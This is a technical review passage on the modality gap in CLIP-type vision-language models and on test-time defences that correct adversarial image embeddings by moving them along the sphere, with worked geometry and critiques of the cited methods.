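Chowers and colleagues attribute the low-dimension explanation to Zhang, Sui and Yeung (2024). It holds that the embeddings of each modality vary in only a few of the available dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse, and that the contrastive loss cannot bring the two groups together in dimensions where neither varies. Chowers and colleagues offer two toy examples against it. In the first, both groups start as round clouds with equal variance in every dimension, and training still ends with a perpendicular gap, so initial collapse is not necessary for a gap. In the second, images and texts start on two parallel lines in a plane, so neither group varies in the direction of the gap. Training still closes the gap completely, so initial collapse is not sufficient either. The gap closes because texts near the middle of their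 line receive more than their share of probability and texts near the ends receive less, so the middle moves away from the images, which bends the line and removes the collapse.

Zhang, Sui and Yeung's explanation still holds in a weaker form. Theorem 3.2 needs a direction in which neither group varies, and in the example with round clouds, training produces one. One could argue that collapse is still the state in which the gap becomes permanent, whether the collapse exists at the start or develops later. On that reading, the second toy example shows only that balanced probabilities are needed as well.

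Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to captions leaving out much of what the images show. A photograph of a dog on a beach shows the breed, the weather and the colour of the towel, while its caption may mention only the dog. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include, so it can't place the image exactly where the text will be. This limits how similar matching pairs can become. Once they reach that limit, the model can reduce its loss only by making non-matching pairs less similar, and since these always consist of an image and a text, the two groups move apart.

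Chowers and colleagues answer with a batch of two images that have the same caption. They derive a gradient that pulls both images to the caption until all three points coincide, and conclude that the imbalance doesn't create a gap. But the calculation doesn't follow from the loss as they define it. Because the two captions are identical, each has a probability of one half given either image, wherever the points lie. Each image also has a probability of one half given the caption whenever the two images are equally far from it. The loss is then 2 log 2, about 1.39, whatever that distance is, and no other arrangement gives a lower loss. The example therefore shows that a duplicate caption doesn't push images and texts apart, but not that training would close an existing gap. It also leaves out the different captions that compete for the same image, which Schrodi and colleagues' argument relies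 on.

Their best reply is a set of experiments with controlled captions. They made a dataset of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit, and they varied how many of the other attributes it listed while keeping the images the same. The more attributes the captions listed, the smaller the gap after training. With complete captions the gap closed even when it had been large at the start, which is hard to reconcile with initialisation as the main cause. They then trained CLIP on CC12M, about 12 million image-text pairs from the web, using full captions, half of each caption or a quarter. The gap was again smaller with fuller captions. The two theorems of Chowers and colleagues do not predict this, though a gap that closes is compatible with them if the matrices were not doubly stochastic.

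Schrodi and colleagues also suggest that the gap helps the model adjust its uncertainty. A model trained on vague captions should be less certain about its matches, and it can lower its confidence by raising the temperature or by moving the embeddings. They fine-tuned a CLIP model trained on full captions on quarter captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with a fixed one. The gap grew considerably more when the temperature was fixed, and both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty. This resembles Levi and Gilboa's argument that an embedding's position encodes the model's confidence, though Schrodi and colleagues do not claim that the change in the gap causes the change in uncertainty.

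Mager and colleagues' experiment with digits shows that incomplete captions can't be the only cause of the gap, because both encoders received images and neither set was systematically less informative. Matching was still imperfect, as it is with vague captions or mislabelled pairs, because random rotation, cropping and noise meant that neither version of a digit exactly determined the other. Imperfect matching combined with a low temperature is probably the best single explanation of how a gap arises, and the starting weights then influence its size.

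## The case that the gap between images and texts makes the model fragile

Chowers and colleagues call the modality gap a bug. They argue that the farther images are from texts, the more easily a small disturbance of the text embeddings changes an image's label. They propose shifting the texts towards the images after training, which they say does not reduce clean accuracy. They prove both claims under stated conditions. Other researchers have linked the gap to poor transfer to new data, oversensitivity to wording and adversarial images, but their evidence is less direct.

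### Why noise matters more at a distance

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an embedding keeps its nearest neighbour in the other group when random noise moves the members of that group. In zero-shot classification, the noise moves the class texts. Write z for a randomly chosen image embedding, T for the set of class texts and ε for the noise:

robustness = P( nearest text to z in T = nearest text to z in T + ε ).

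This measure counts unchanged labels, whether or not they are correct. If CLIP mistakes a dog for a frog both before and after the noise is added, the image still counts as robust. The noise does not change the pixels.

Theorem 3.4 concerns an image that is nearer to one class text, t₁, than to another, t₂. The boundary between the classes runs halfway between the texts. Noise in the texts tilts the boundary around their midpoint, and a given tilt shifts it more at points farther from the midpoint. An image far from the texts is therefore more likely to end up on the other side.

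Let μ be the midpoint of the two texts and y = z − μ the image's position measured from there. The image belongs to t₁ as long as (t₁ − t₂)·y is positive. Because both texts have length one, this product equals the difference between the image's two cosine similarities. Suppose the noise is independent for the two texts, with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate. It then changes t₁ − t₂ by a random vector η with variance 2σ² in every coordinate. Leaving aside any movement of the midpoint, which the theorem excludes by assumption, the new difference is

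(t₁ − t₂)·y + η·y, where Var(η·y) = 2σ²‖y‖².

The typical size of the disturbance is therefore proportional to the image's distance from the texts. Chowers and colleagues assume that the gap vector is perpendicular to the differences within each group. Under this assumption, moving the image towards the texts by the whole gap vector leaves (t₁ − t₂)·y unchanged and, by Pythagoras' theorem, reduces ‖y‖² by the squared length of the gap. The label is then less likely to change, because the typical disturbance is smaller and the difference it must exceed is the same.

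The image from earlier has similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 to two texts whose similarity to each other is 0.8. The difference is 0.03, and the image is about 1.2 from the texts' midpoint. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.025, the disturbance has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.025 × 1.2 = 0.042, and the label has about a 76 per cent chance of staying the same. If that distance, ‖y‖, falls to 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.032 and the chance rises to about 83 per cent. That reduction requires closing a gap of 0.79, nearly all of the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP.

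In 512 dimensions, this noise moves each text by about 0.57, almost as far as the 0.63 between the two texts. The label usually stays the same because most of the movement is in directions that don't affect this image's scores.

The theorem assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. In their supplement, Chowers and colleagues treat noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix C, for which the variance of the disturbance is 2yᵀCy. The image should then move in whichever direction reduces yᵀCy without changing the clean ranking, and this direction may not point towards the texts. If the noise has no variance along the gap, closing the gap makes no difference.

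The benefit also depends on how a system compares embeddings. Chowers and colleagues use straight-line distance, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity on the sphere, but noisy texts no longer lie on the sphere. If a system instead ranks them by dot product without rescaling, the disturbance in the example has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.025 = 0.035, because z has length one, and the label stays the same with a probability of 80 per cent. Shifting all the texts by the same vector adds the same amount to every score, so this probability doesn't depend on the gap. More than half of the improvement from 76 to 83 per cent therefore offsets a disadvantage of straight-line distance at the original gap, and the shift would not help a search engine that ranks stored embeddings by dot product.

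### Moving the texts without changing clean predictions

Theorem 3.5 gives the condition under which a shift is harmless. Add the same vector v to every text. The squared distance from an image z to a text t becomes

‖z − t − v‖² = ‖z − t‖² − 2v·z + 2v·t + ‖v‖².

The second and last terms are the same for all texts, and so is v·t if v is perpendicular to the differences between texts. An image's squared distances to the texts then all change by the same amount, so its nearest text stays the same. This holds for any number of texts and a shift of any size, including one that widens the gap. The shifted texts no longer have length one, but they all have the same length, so rescaling them to the unit hypersphere wouldn't change the clean ranking either.

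Together the theorems suggest a simple algorithm. It starts from the gap vector g, which points from the mean text to the mean image. A principal component analysis of the texts then finds the directions V along which they vary. The algorithm removes the part of the gap vector that lies in those directions,

g′ = g − VVᵀg,

and adds g′ to every text. CLIP then assigns each image to the nearest shifted text by straight-line distance. None of this requires retraining, and the class texts need only one shift.

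Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that g′ can be much shorter than g. Ten class texts differ in at most nine directions, but the 1,000 class texts of ImageNet can vary in all 512 dimensions of the space, which would leave no perpendicular direction. They therefore offer an approximate version that removes only the directions in which the texts vary by more than a chosen threshold. A larger threshold closes more of the gap, but the guarantee for clean predictions no longer holds exactly. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the variance, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent while robustness rose by up to about 10 per cent. They tested two sizes of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google.

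### Why earlier attempts to change the gap had mixed results

The projection step matters because shifting embeddings along the raw gap vector does change clean predictions. Liang and colleagues varied the gap of CLIP ViT-B/16 in this way. They compared the accuracy at CLIP's original gap with the best accuracy they found at other distances:

| Dataset | Accuracy at the original gap (%) | Best accuracy after changing the gap (%) | Better direction |
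|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.13 | 90.81 | Larger gap |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.58 | 67.37 | Smaller gap |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.10 | 56.45 | Smaller gap |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89 | 53.96 | Larger gap |
| Hateful Memes | 58.00 | 58.11 | Larger gap |

Most of these differences are small, and they go in both directions. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP less likely to give photographs of faces an offensive label, in every racial group tested, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Liang and colleagues therefore doubted that having no gap would be desirable. Chowers and colleagues got equally inconsistent results when they shifted the texts along the raw gap vector. Some models classified ImageNet slightly better with a wider gap, while others retrieved MS-COCO captions best with the gap unchanged.

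The formula behind Theorem 3.5 explains the inconsistency. Since the original texts have length one, ranking them by distance after a shift of g is the same as ranking them by z·t − g·t. The second term is a penalty for each class that doesn't depend on the image. If the gap isn't exactly perpendicular to the texts, some classes receive a larger penalty than others, and accuracy rises or falls depending on whether CLIP had been choosing those classes too often.

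Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the size of this effect in two CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder on five datasets. They first found the direction in which the combined cloud of images and texts varies most. Across a wider set of models and datasets, this direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. They then subtracted the average image's component along this direction from every image, without making the direction perpendicular to the class texts. This changed 27 per cent of all predictions, but accuracy fell only from 60.71 to 58.65 per cent, because 7.8 per cent of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8 per cent from wrong to right.

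If the gap had been exactly perpendicular to the texts, none of those predictions would have changed. So although the measured angles are close to 90°, the gap's component along the texts is large compared with the small differences in similarity that decide between classes. This supports Chowers and colleagues' decision to project the gap vector before using it.

But a method that removes the whole gap can also improve accuracy. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted each group's mean from its members and rescaled the results, accuracy rose by 2.47 points. The same operation slightly worsened retrieval between images and captions, in both directions, but greatly improved searches through a mixed collection of images and texts. The length of the remaining gap is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work.

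### Tests with noise, rounding and rewording

Chowers and colleagues first tested their algorithm under conditions close to those of the theorem. They added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings of several pretrained models, closed or widened the gap to various degrees, and averaged the share of unchanged labels over 100 samples of noise. Besides zero-shot classification, they used A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures. To answer a question, the model embeds it together with each possible answer and chooses the combination most similar to the picture.

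Robustness rose steadily in all models and tasks as the gap closed, and fell when it widened. Stronger noise lowered robustness overall without changing this pattern. Clean accuracy stayed the same, as Theorem 3.5 predicts. On CIFAR-10, closing the gap also improved robustness to three other noise distributions (uniform, Laplacian and Student's t), each with a standard deviation of 0.025. The variance formula predicts this because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

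Chowers and colleagues next tested the rounding errors that arise when a system quantises embeddings, storing each coordinate as one of a limited number of levels. They divided the range from −3 to 3 into various numbers of intervals and rounded both image and text embeddings after closing the gap. For several versions of CLIP, considerably more labels stayed the same when the gap was smaller. Rounding errors don't always average to zero, so minimising the gap between the rounded embeddings worked better than minimising it between the original ones.

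The practical value of this result depends on the range they chose. Every coordinate of a unit vector lies between −1 and 1, so about two thirds of the levels go unused for ordinary CLIP embeddings. In 512 dimensions, a typical coordinate is only about 0.04 in magnitude. A narrower range would reduce the rounding error, and an engineer would probably try that before moving any embeddings.

Rewording is the most realistic of the three tests, but it fits the theory worst. Chowers and colleagues embedded the ImageNet class names with more than 400 different templates and compared these embeddings with those for "a photo of a". The differences were strongly correlated across coordinates and did not average to zero. They also lay almost entirely in the directions along which texts already vary, with little or no variance along the gap. These findings all violate the assumptions of Theorem 3.4.

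For the test, Chowers and colleagues drew 500 random samples of answers for each A-OKVQA question. Each sample replaced the correct answer with another that the dataset also accepts, and the wrong answers with three drawn at random from the dataset's full list of answers. They measured accuracy rather than whether the model's choice stayed the same, because the wrong answers were now completely different texts. Accuracy on these samples increased greatly as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original answers stayed the same.

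This improvement is real, but Theorem 3.4 can't explain it. The replaced answers are still unit vectors, so if they all had the same component along the shift, Theorem 3.5 would apply to them as well, and their ranking, including its mistakes, could not have changed. The shift must therefore have raised the scores of some replacement answers relative to others. The fixed penalty is again a likely reason. A text that lies closer to the images in general has a higher similarity to all of them, and the shift removes some of this advantage, so a random wrong answer of this kind would rank first less often. The shift would then be correcting a bias between texts, and comparing the penalties of right and wrong answers could test this. The design also changes the wrong answers together with the wording of the right one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

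### Brittle text encoders

Small changes in wording also cause problems when CLIP is used for search. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, took 190 queries from a series of video-search evaluations and edited them in ways that mostly preserved their meaning. Some edits changed only spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Others reduced the query to its keywords or reordered them, and the rest used synonyms or paraphrases. Seven CLIP-type models then ranked about a million video frames for the original and edited queries.

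Their measure of instability runs from 0, if the two rankings are identical, to 1, if they have nothing in common, and gives more weight to the top of the rankings. They estimated a baseline of 0.568 across models. Keyword extraction and paraphrasing disturbed the rankings most. Even adding a full stop to a query changed the results, although it has no bearing on which frames are relevant.

Tran and Rossetto also wanted to know which edits cause a larger change than the movement of the text embedding would justify. Their brittleness index is the logarithm of

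instability × (average distance between different queries) / (distance between original and edited query),

where distance is one minus cosine similarity. By this measure, changes of punctuation and capitals were the worst. They conclude that decision boundaries are so thin that even minimal edits can cross them.

The choice of distance may account for part of this finding. For small angles, one minus the cosine is about half the square of the angle. If one edit rotates a query by a tenth as much as another, its distance is therefore only about a hundredth as large. If it also disturbs the ranking a tenth as much, the ratio inside the logarithm is ten times as large. The index thus tends to rise as edits become smaller, even for a model whose rankings change in proportion to the angle. Geodesic distance, which is the angle itself, would avoid this. The differences between models are easier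 to trust, since two models with better text encoders scored well on both measures. One was trained to withstand changes to individual characters, and the other used a large language model to encode the query.

Tran and Rossetto mention the modality gap and the off-centre shells that Levi and Gilboa described as possible causes, but they didn't vary either of them. Theorem 3.4 gives little support to the modality gap as a cause, because in their experiment the query moves while the candidates stay fixed. If an edit moves the query by δ, the difference between the scores of two images z₁ and z₂ changes by δ·(z₁ − z₂). This expression doesn't include the distance from the query to the images. A ranking is fragile when many images have nearly equal scores, which can happen with or without a gap.

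### Closing the gap during fine-tuning

The idea that the gap between images and texts makes CLIP less robust is older than the two theorems. In *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023), Oh, So and colleagues argued that CLIP has poor alignment and uniformity because its image and text embeddings form two separate clusters, and that this might limit how well the embeddings transfer to new data. Ordinary fine-tuning left the clusters in place, which they attributed to CLIP's low temperature and a shortage of wrong captions that are hard to tell from the right one.

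Their method creates harder rivals. It mixes the embedding a of an image with the embedding b of its caption along the surface of the sphere. If θ is the angle between them and λ a random number from 0 to 1, the mixture is

m = a sin(λθ)/sin θ + b sin((1 − λ)θ)/sin θ.

This point lies on the shortest path between the two embeddings. During fine-tuning, such mixtures replace other images' captions as the wrong answers in the contrastive loss. Because a mixture is partly an image, it is usually more similar to the images than a caption is, so the model has to move the correct caption closer to its image to outrank the mixture. The complete method also mixes images with images and texts with texts.

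To test robustness to natural changes in the data, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 images per ImageNet class and evaluated it on ImageNet and four variants, including sketches and newly collected photographs. Average accuracy on the four variants was 42.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.1 per cent with the best version of their method. But CLIP without fine-tuning scored 47.8 per cent, so the method prevented only part of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning. Combining the method with WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, raised the average to 49.7 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for WiSE-FT alone.

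They also compared mixing along the sphere with mixing along a straight line and then rescaling. Averaged over the ImageNet datasets, the spherical version was better by 0.1 points at temperature 0.01 and by 1.3 points at 0.05. Since both follow the same arc, one would expect a small difference.

Other experiments showed better-calibrated confidence in image-text retrieval and mostly small gains in recognising emotions from videos when the sound, text or picture was missing. None of the tests involved adversarial images. Oh and colleagues warn that raising alignment and uniformity too far harmed retrieval in some cases. Their results are compatible with the view that the gap makes CLIP fragile, but the method changes the whole encoder, so other changes could be responsible for the improvement.

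### Alignment as a defence against adversarial images

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, apply the argument to adversarial images. They argue that CLIP's image and text embeddings are already poorly aligned, and that attacks worsen this by scattering the image embeddings and pushing them further from the text embeddings. Their test-time defence, COLA, is meant to restore the alignment.

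COLA collects 50 descriptions of each class, most of them written by a language model, and finds the 256 directions that capture most of the variation in their embeddings. It projects the image embedding onto the subspace spanned by these directions, on the assumption that an attack mainly adds components outside it. It also makes four altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping or resizing. The original and its copies form one group of points, and the descriptions of a class form another. COLA then computes the optimal transport distance between the groups, which is the smallest total distance over all ways of matching one to the other, where the distance between two points is one minus their cosine similarity. It predicts the class with the smallest optimal transport distance.

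With a perturbation budget of 1/255, COLA raised the robust accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet from 1.1 to 50.0 per cent, and its clean accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Across nine other datasets, it raised average robust accuracy from 2.4 to 46.2 per cent. The gain on those nine datasets was smaller for other encoders, with robust accuracy reaching 20.7 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 24.6 per cent for ViT-L/14. At a budget of 4/255, ViT-B/32 with COLA still classified 43.8 per cent of Caltech101 images correctly, but only 6.9 per cent of images in an aircraft dataset.

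These improvements are large, but better alignment is probably not the main reason for them. Projecting an image onto a subspace that contains the texts doesn't change its dot product with any of them. It only shortens the image vector, which raises its cosine similarity to every text by the same factor. The attacked image therefore looks better aligned, and its margin grows, but the most similar text stays the same. In practice, 256 directions don't capture the descriptions completely, and the factor differs between the copies of an image, so the projection can still have some effect.

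Zhu and colleagues compared COLA with a version that used optimal transport without the projection, and found that the projection added at most a little over 3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and its variants. Nearly all of the rise on ImageNet must therefore come from the other parts of the method, which combine several copies of the image with many descriptions. Test-Time Transformation Ensembling, an older defence that only averages over altered copies, already reached a robust accuracy of 50.3 per cent on pictures of pets and 67.6 per cent on Caltech101, far above unprotected CLIP. COLA reached 77.2 and 75.3 per cent. An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact position of each pixel, so cropping or resizing can disrupt it whether or not there is a modality gap.

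## The case that adversarial images can be corrected by moving their embeddings along the sphere

Cropping or resizing an attacked image can disrupt the perturbation, which probably explains most of the effect of Zhu and colleagues' defence. Other researchers go further than averaging such altered copies by comparing their embeddings with the attacked image's. They treat the difference as a trace of the attack and move the attacked image's embedding back along the sphere. None of this requires retraining. If this correction works, a few angles contain enough information to undo an attack, whether or not there is a modality gap.

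### What altered copies reveal

Flipping an attacked image, or slightly rotating or warping it, leaves the content recognisable but removes much of the perturbation's effect, so the altered copy's embedding should lie closer to that of the unattacked image. Different alterations should therefore shift an attacked image's embedding in roughly the same direction. A clean image has no perturbation, so the embeddings of its altered copies should scatter around its own.

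Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, compared two directions from each attacked image's embedding, one towards the average embedding of the image's altered copies and the other towards the embedding of the unattacked image. The attacks targeted plain CLIP ViT-B/16, not the defence, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Over five datasets, the average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, or angles of 17° to 20°. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The direction to the centre of the image's true class, which they computed from correctly classified clean images, matched almost as well, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.93.

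These measurements compare only image embeddings, so they support the idea independently of any classification score. But they concern only the direction of the move, and the copies are a poor guide to how far the embedding should go. Liu and colleagues got a robust accuracy of 34.8 per cent when they replaced each attacked embedding with the average of its copies, and 92.1 per cent when they moved it 2.5 times as far in the same direction. Both figures are averages over 15 datasets and three combinations of encoder and attack. The higher one is well above CLIP's accuracy on the clean images, so the longer step must do something besides restoring the clean embedding.

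### Anchors made with random noise

Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) presented an early defence of this kind, now known as AOM, in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They had found that adding Gaussian noise to attacked images greatly improved CLIP's accuracy on them. AOM uses these noisy copies as an anchor, a reference point for setting the direction in which to move the attacked embedding. They report an average improvement in robust accuracy of 9.77 per cent over 16 datasets.

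Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, give the formula. Let z be the embedding of the image and ā the average embedding of its noisy copies. The corrected embedding is

z̃ = z + α(ā − z) = αā − (α − 1)z.

With α = 1, the average of the copies replaces the original. A larger α moves the embedding past that average. Malik and colleagues used α = 1.2, for which the second form of the equation gives 1.2ā − 0.2z, so the defence subtracts part of the attacked embedding from the average of the copies. This lowers each class's score in proportion to its similarity to the attacked embedding, so the class that the attack promoted loses the most.

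Rescaling z̃ to length one puts it on the great circle through z and ā, so AOM already corrects embeddings by moving them along the sphere, although it never computes an angle.

AOM makes copies crudely, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 steps out of 255, or about six times a budget of 4/255. When Malik and colleagues reran AOM on 12 datasets, it raised robust accuracy at that budget from 0.1 to 49.6 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 66.5 to 50.6 per cent. At a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was only 13.3 per cent.

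They attribute this decline to the fixed strength of the correction. The noise level that gave the best accuracy rose with the attack's budget, so noise strong enough to correct a large perturbation overcorrects a small one, and the defender doesn't know how large the perturbation is. Their own defence, ReACT-CLIP, sets the noise level for each image according to how its embedding responds to weak and stronger noise, and leaves images that appear clean unchanged. It also takes a larger step (α = 2). Robust accuracy stayed close to 60 per cent for attack budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and clean accuracy was 65.4 per cent. Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the others unchanged, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from tests that attack every image.

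### Purification towards a text

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) corrects an attacked image's embedding using an anchor that doesn't come from copies of the image. It adapts purification, which repairs an attacked input by making it more probable under a model of normal inputs. Earlier purification methods changed the image's pixels, usually with a diffusion model, and were slow.

The argument for doing so starts from a measure of risk: how far the purification process departs from an exact reversal of the attack. Zhang and colleagues derive the bound

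risk ≥ ½ E‖∇ log p(x)‖² σ²Δt − KL(attacked ‖ clean),

where x is an attacked input, p is the probability density, σ²Δt reflects the size of the perturbation, and KL measures how different the distributions of attacked and clean inputs are. The bound is low where the density is smooth and attacked inputs are easy to tell from clean ones. On 512 ImageNet images, the KL term was several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. This makes embeddings a reasonable place to try purification, but a low lower bound only allows the risk to be low. It doesn't guarantee that any particular method achieves this.

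CLIPure comes in two versions. CLIPure-Diff estimates how probable an embedding is by using part of the image generator DALL-E 2. This part is a diffusion model that produces CLIP image embeddings from text. CLIPure-Cos replaces the estimate with a simpler one, the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of the text "a photo of a.", which names no class. Both versions repeatedly move the image embedding in the direction that raises the estimate and rescale it to length one at each step. CLIPure-Cos takes 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP, compared with 28 times for CLIPure-Diff and about 6,000 times for DiffPure, a well-known method that works on pixels.

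The high robust accuracies reported for CLIPure are not evidence of robustness, because Zhang and colleagues have since traced them to an error in their code that prevented the attack from accounting for the correction. CLIPure-Cos had scored 91.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 72.6 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255. CLIPure-Diff had scored 88.0 and 65.0 per cent on the same tests.

For CLIPure-Cos, the geometry shows why the correction could not have worked as intended. Let b be the unit embedding of the blank text. The gradient of the cosine similarity at a unit vector z is

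b − (b·z)z,

which is perpendicular to z and points along the sphere towards b. Every step therefore stays on the great circle through z and b, and the result is always a mixture of these two vectors. CLIPure-Cos uses ten steps with a step size of 30, which is enormous. If the image starts 75° from the blank text, the first step rotates it by 88°, past the text and 13° beyond it. The second brings it back to 69° from the text, on its original side. After ten steps it is 58° from the text, or 17° from where it started.

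Zhang and colleagues cite this oscillation as the reason why clean accuracy survives such large steps. It also explains why the method can't repair an attack. Apart from rounding, the final embedding in the example is 0.88z + 0.30b, so the score of a class with text embedding t is

0.88 z·t + 0.30 b·t.

The second term adds a fixed preference for some classes over others, and the image affects only the term's weight, through its angle to the blank text. An attack can send one picture of a dog towards "frog" and another towards "truck", but the correction pulls both towards the same point. CLIPure-Diff doesn't have this limitation, because its direction depends on the whole embedding. A correction needs an anchor that carries information about the individual image, which altered copies of the image provide.

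### Agreement between the copies

Liu and colleagues' defence, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), makes 31 altered copies of the image by cropping and flipping it, reducing the number of colour levels, compressing it as a JPEG, adding noise, and blurring or filtering it. From these copies and the original, DBD keeps the 16 embeddings for which CLIP's predictions are most confident. This removes spoiled copies, such as a crop that shows only background.

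DBD then subtracts the original image's embedding z from each copy's embedding z_i and averages these differences. Its score is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average. A score near 1 means that all the alterations move the embedding in nearly the same direction. If the score exceeds 0.8, DBD treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding by 2.5 times the average difference. Otherwise it uses the average of the copies' embeddings, which tends to make predictions on clean images slightly more stable.

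DBD averaged 91.3 per cent robust accuracy with ViT-B/32 and 93.8 per cent with ViT-B/16 across ten datasets at a budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.7 to 64.1 per cent with ViT-B/32 and from 67.9 to 67.8 per cent with ViT-B/16.

A defence from November 2025 has almost the same design but uses fewer copies, which it makes by flipping the image and rotating it by small angles. It computes the mean drift, which is the average difference between the original image's embedding and those of the copies, and measures how well the individual differences agree with it. The defence moves the embedding, by seven times the mean drift, only if this consistency is above 0.85. At a budget of 4/255, average robust accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 62.6 to 60.2 per cent.

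The equations printed for this defence probably contain a sign error. They subtract the copies from the original and then add the result, which would move an attacked embedding away from the copies and further in the direction of the attack. The accompanying explanation describes a recovery towards the correct class, and DBD's formula has the opposite sign.

### Adaptive Geodesic Correction

*AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the spherical geometry explicit. Its method, Adaptive Geodesic Correction, measures the angle between an image's embedding and its anchor, then rotates the embedding by a multiple of that angle. It corrects every image by an amount that varies continuously, with no threshold separating clean images from attacked ones.

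The first step is to make 32 copies with a random change of perspective, as if someone had photographed the picture from slightly different angles. CLIP embeds each copy as a unit vector z_i. The anchor is their sum, rescaled to length one:

a = Σ z_i / ‖Σ z_i‖.

The angle between the image z and the anchor is θ = arccos(z·a). To find the direction of travel, AGC removes from a the part that is parallel to z and rescales what remains:

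u = (a − (a·z)z) / ‖a − (a·z)z‖.

This unit tangent direction, u, points along the surface towards the anchor. Rotating z by φ in this direction gives z cos φ + u sin φ, so the geodesic reaches the anchor at φ = θ and continues past it along the same great circle. Li and colleagues use the anchor only to set the direction, so the corrected embedding can end up before or after it.

Two quantities determine how far to go. The deviation D is the average of 1 − z_i·z over all copies, and is large if the copies have moved far from the original. The consistency C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of different copies, and is large if they lie close to one another. AGC restricts D to values between 0 and 1 and rescales C to (C + 1)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1. With the exponent of 0.9 that Li and colleagues chose, the two combine into a correction score:

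s = D^0.9 × (C + 1)/2.

The step factor then lies between a cautious value of 0.45 and a strong one of 2.25:

β = 0.45 + (2.25 − 0.45)s.

Finally, AGC rotates the image by β times its angle to the anchor,

z̃ = z cos(βθ) + u sin(βθ),

and predicts the class whose text is most similar to z̃. Nothing in this calculation uses the class texts until the last step, and none of it needs gradients.

The deviation matters much more than the consistency. If D = 0.5, lowering the consistency from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the step factor only from 1.32 to 1.13, so the embedding would still go past the anchor. A larger deviation also increases both the step factor and the angle it multiplies, because the copies lie farther from the original. With a consistency of 0.9, the correction passes the anchor once D exceeds about 0.28.

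### Two corrections worked through

Suppose an image has a deviation of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.8, as an attacked image might. The score is 0.5^0.9 × 0.9 = 0.48, and the step factor is 0.45 + 1.8 × 0.48, or about 1.32. The deviation and consistency also determine the angle to the anchor. The average of the 32 copies has a squared length of 1/32 + (31/32) × 0.8 = 0.806, so its length is 0.898. The cosine of the angle is then 0.5/0.898 = 0.557, which puts the anchor 56° away. AGC rotates the embedding by 1.32 times that angle, or 74°, which takes it 18° past the anchor.

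A second image has a deviation of 0.1 and a consistency of 0.9, which would be more typical of a clean image. Its score is 0.1^0.9 × 0.95 = 0.12, and its step factor is about 0.67. The anchor is 19° away, and the rotation is 12°. This is still much more than the 2.7° that separated the earlier example image from misclassification, so a rotation this large could in principle change many clean predictions.

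Writing the corrected embedding as a mixture of z and a shows why it usually doesn't. For a rotation by φ towards an anchor at angle θ,

z̃ = [sin(θ − φ) z + sin φ a] / sin θ.

For the second image, this gives 0.34z + 0.67a. Both weights are positive, as they are whenever AGC stops short of the anchor, so if the correct class scores highest for both the image and the anchor, it also scores highest for the mixture. However long the rotation is, a correct prediction on a clean image can then become wrong only if the copies are so poor that CLIP misclassifies the anchor.

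For the first image, the correction is 1.16a − 0.37z. The weight of the attacked embedding is now negative, as in AOM. Suppose the attack has given the image a margin of −0.10, and the copies have recovered only partly, so that the anchor has a margin of −0.02 against the same rival. CLIP would misclassify both. The corrected embedding has a margin against that rival of

1.16 × (−0.02) − 0.37 × (−0.10) = 0.014,

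so the correct class now wins, although it loses at the anchor and at the starting point. A correction that stopped at the anchor would have failed. This agrees with the large difference that Liu and colleagues found between stopping at the average of the copies and going beyond it.

Given the same copies, the other defences that use copies would move the embedding along the same great circle but stop at different points. In practice each defence makes its copies differently, so the following comparison holds the copies fixed to isolate the rule for the step.

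| Rule | Rotation with deviation 0.5 and consistency 0.8 | Rotation with deviation 0.1 and consistency 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the copies | 56° | 19° |
| AOM, α = 1.2 | 66° | 23° |
| AGC | 74° | 12° |
| DBD | 98° | 19° |
| Seven times the mean drift, threshold 0.85 | 116° | 0° |

The last two rules treat the images differently because their measure of agreement differs from AGC's consistency. AGC's consistency describes how close the copies are to one another, and it is higher for the second image than for the first. DBD's score describes whether the copies have all moved in the same direction from the original. If the copies are evenly arranged, the cosine similarity between two of their displacements is

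1 − (1 − C)/(2D).

This is 0.8 for the first image and 0.5 for the second, which gives DBD scores of about 0.9 and 0.7. The first image is above both thresholds and the second is below both. The copies of the second image form a tight cluster, but they surround the original more than they lie to one side of it.

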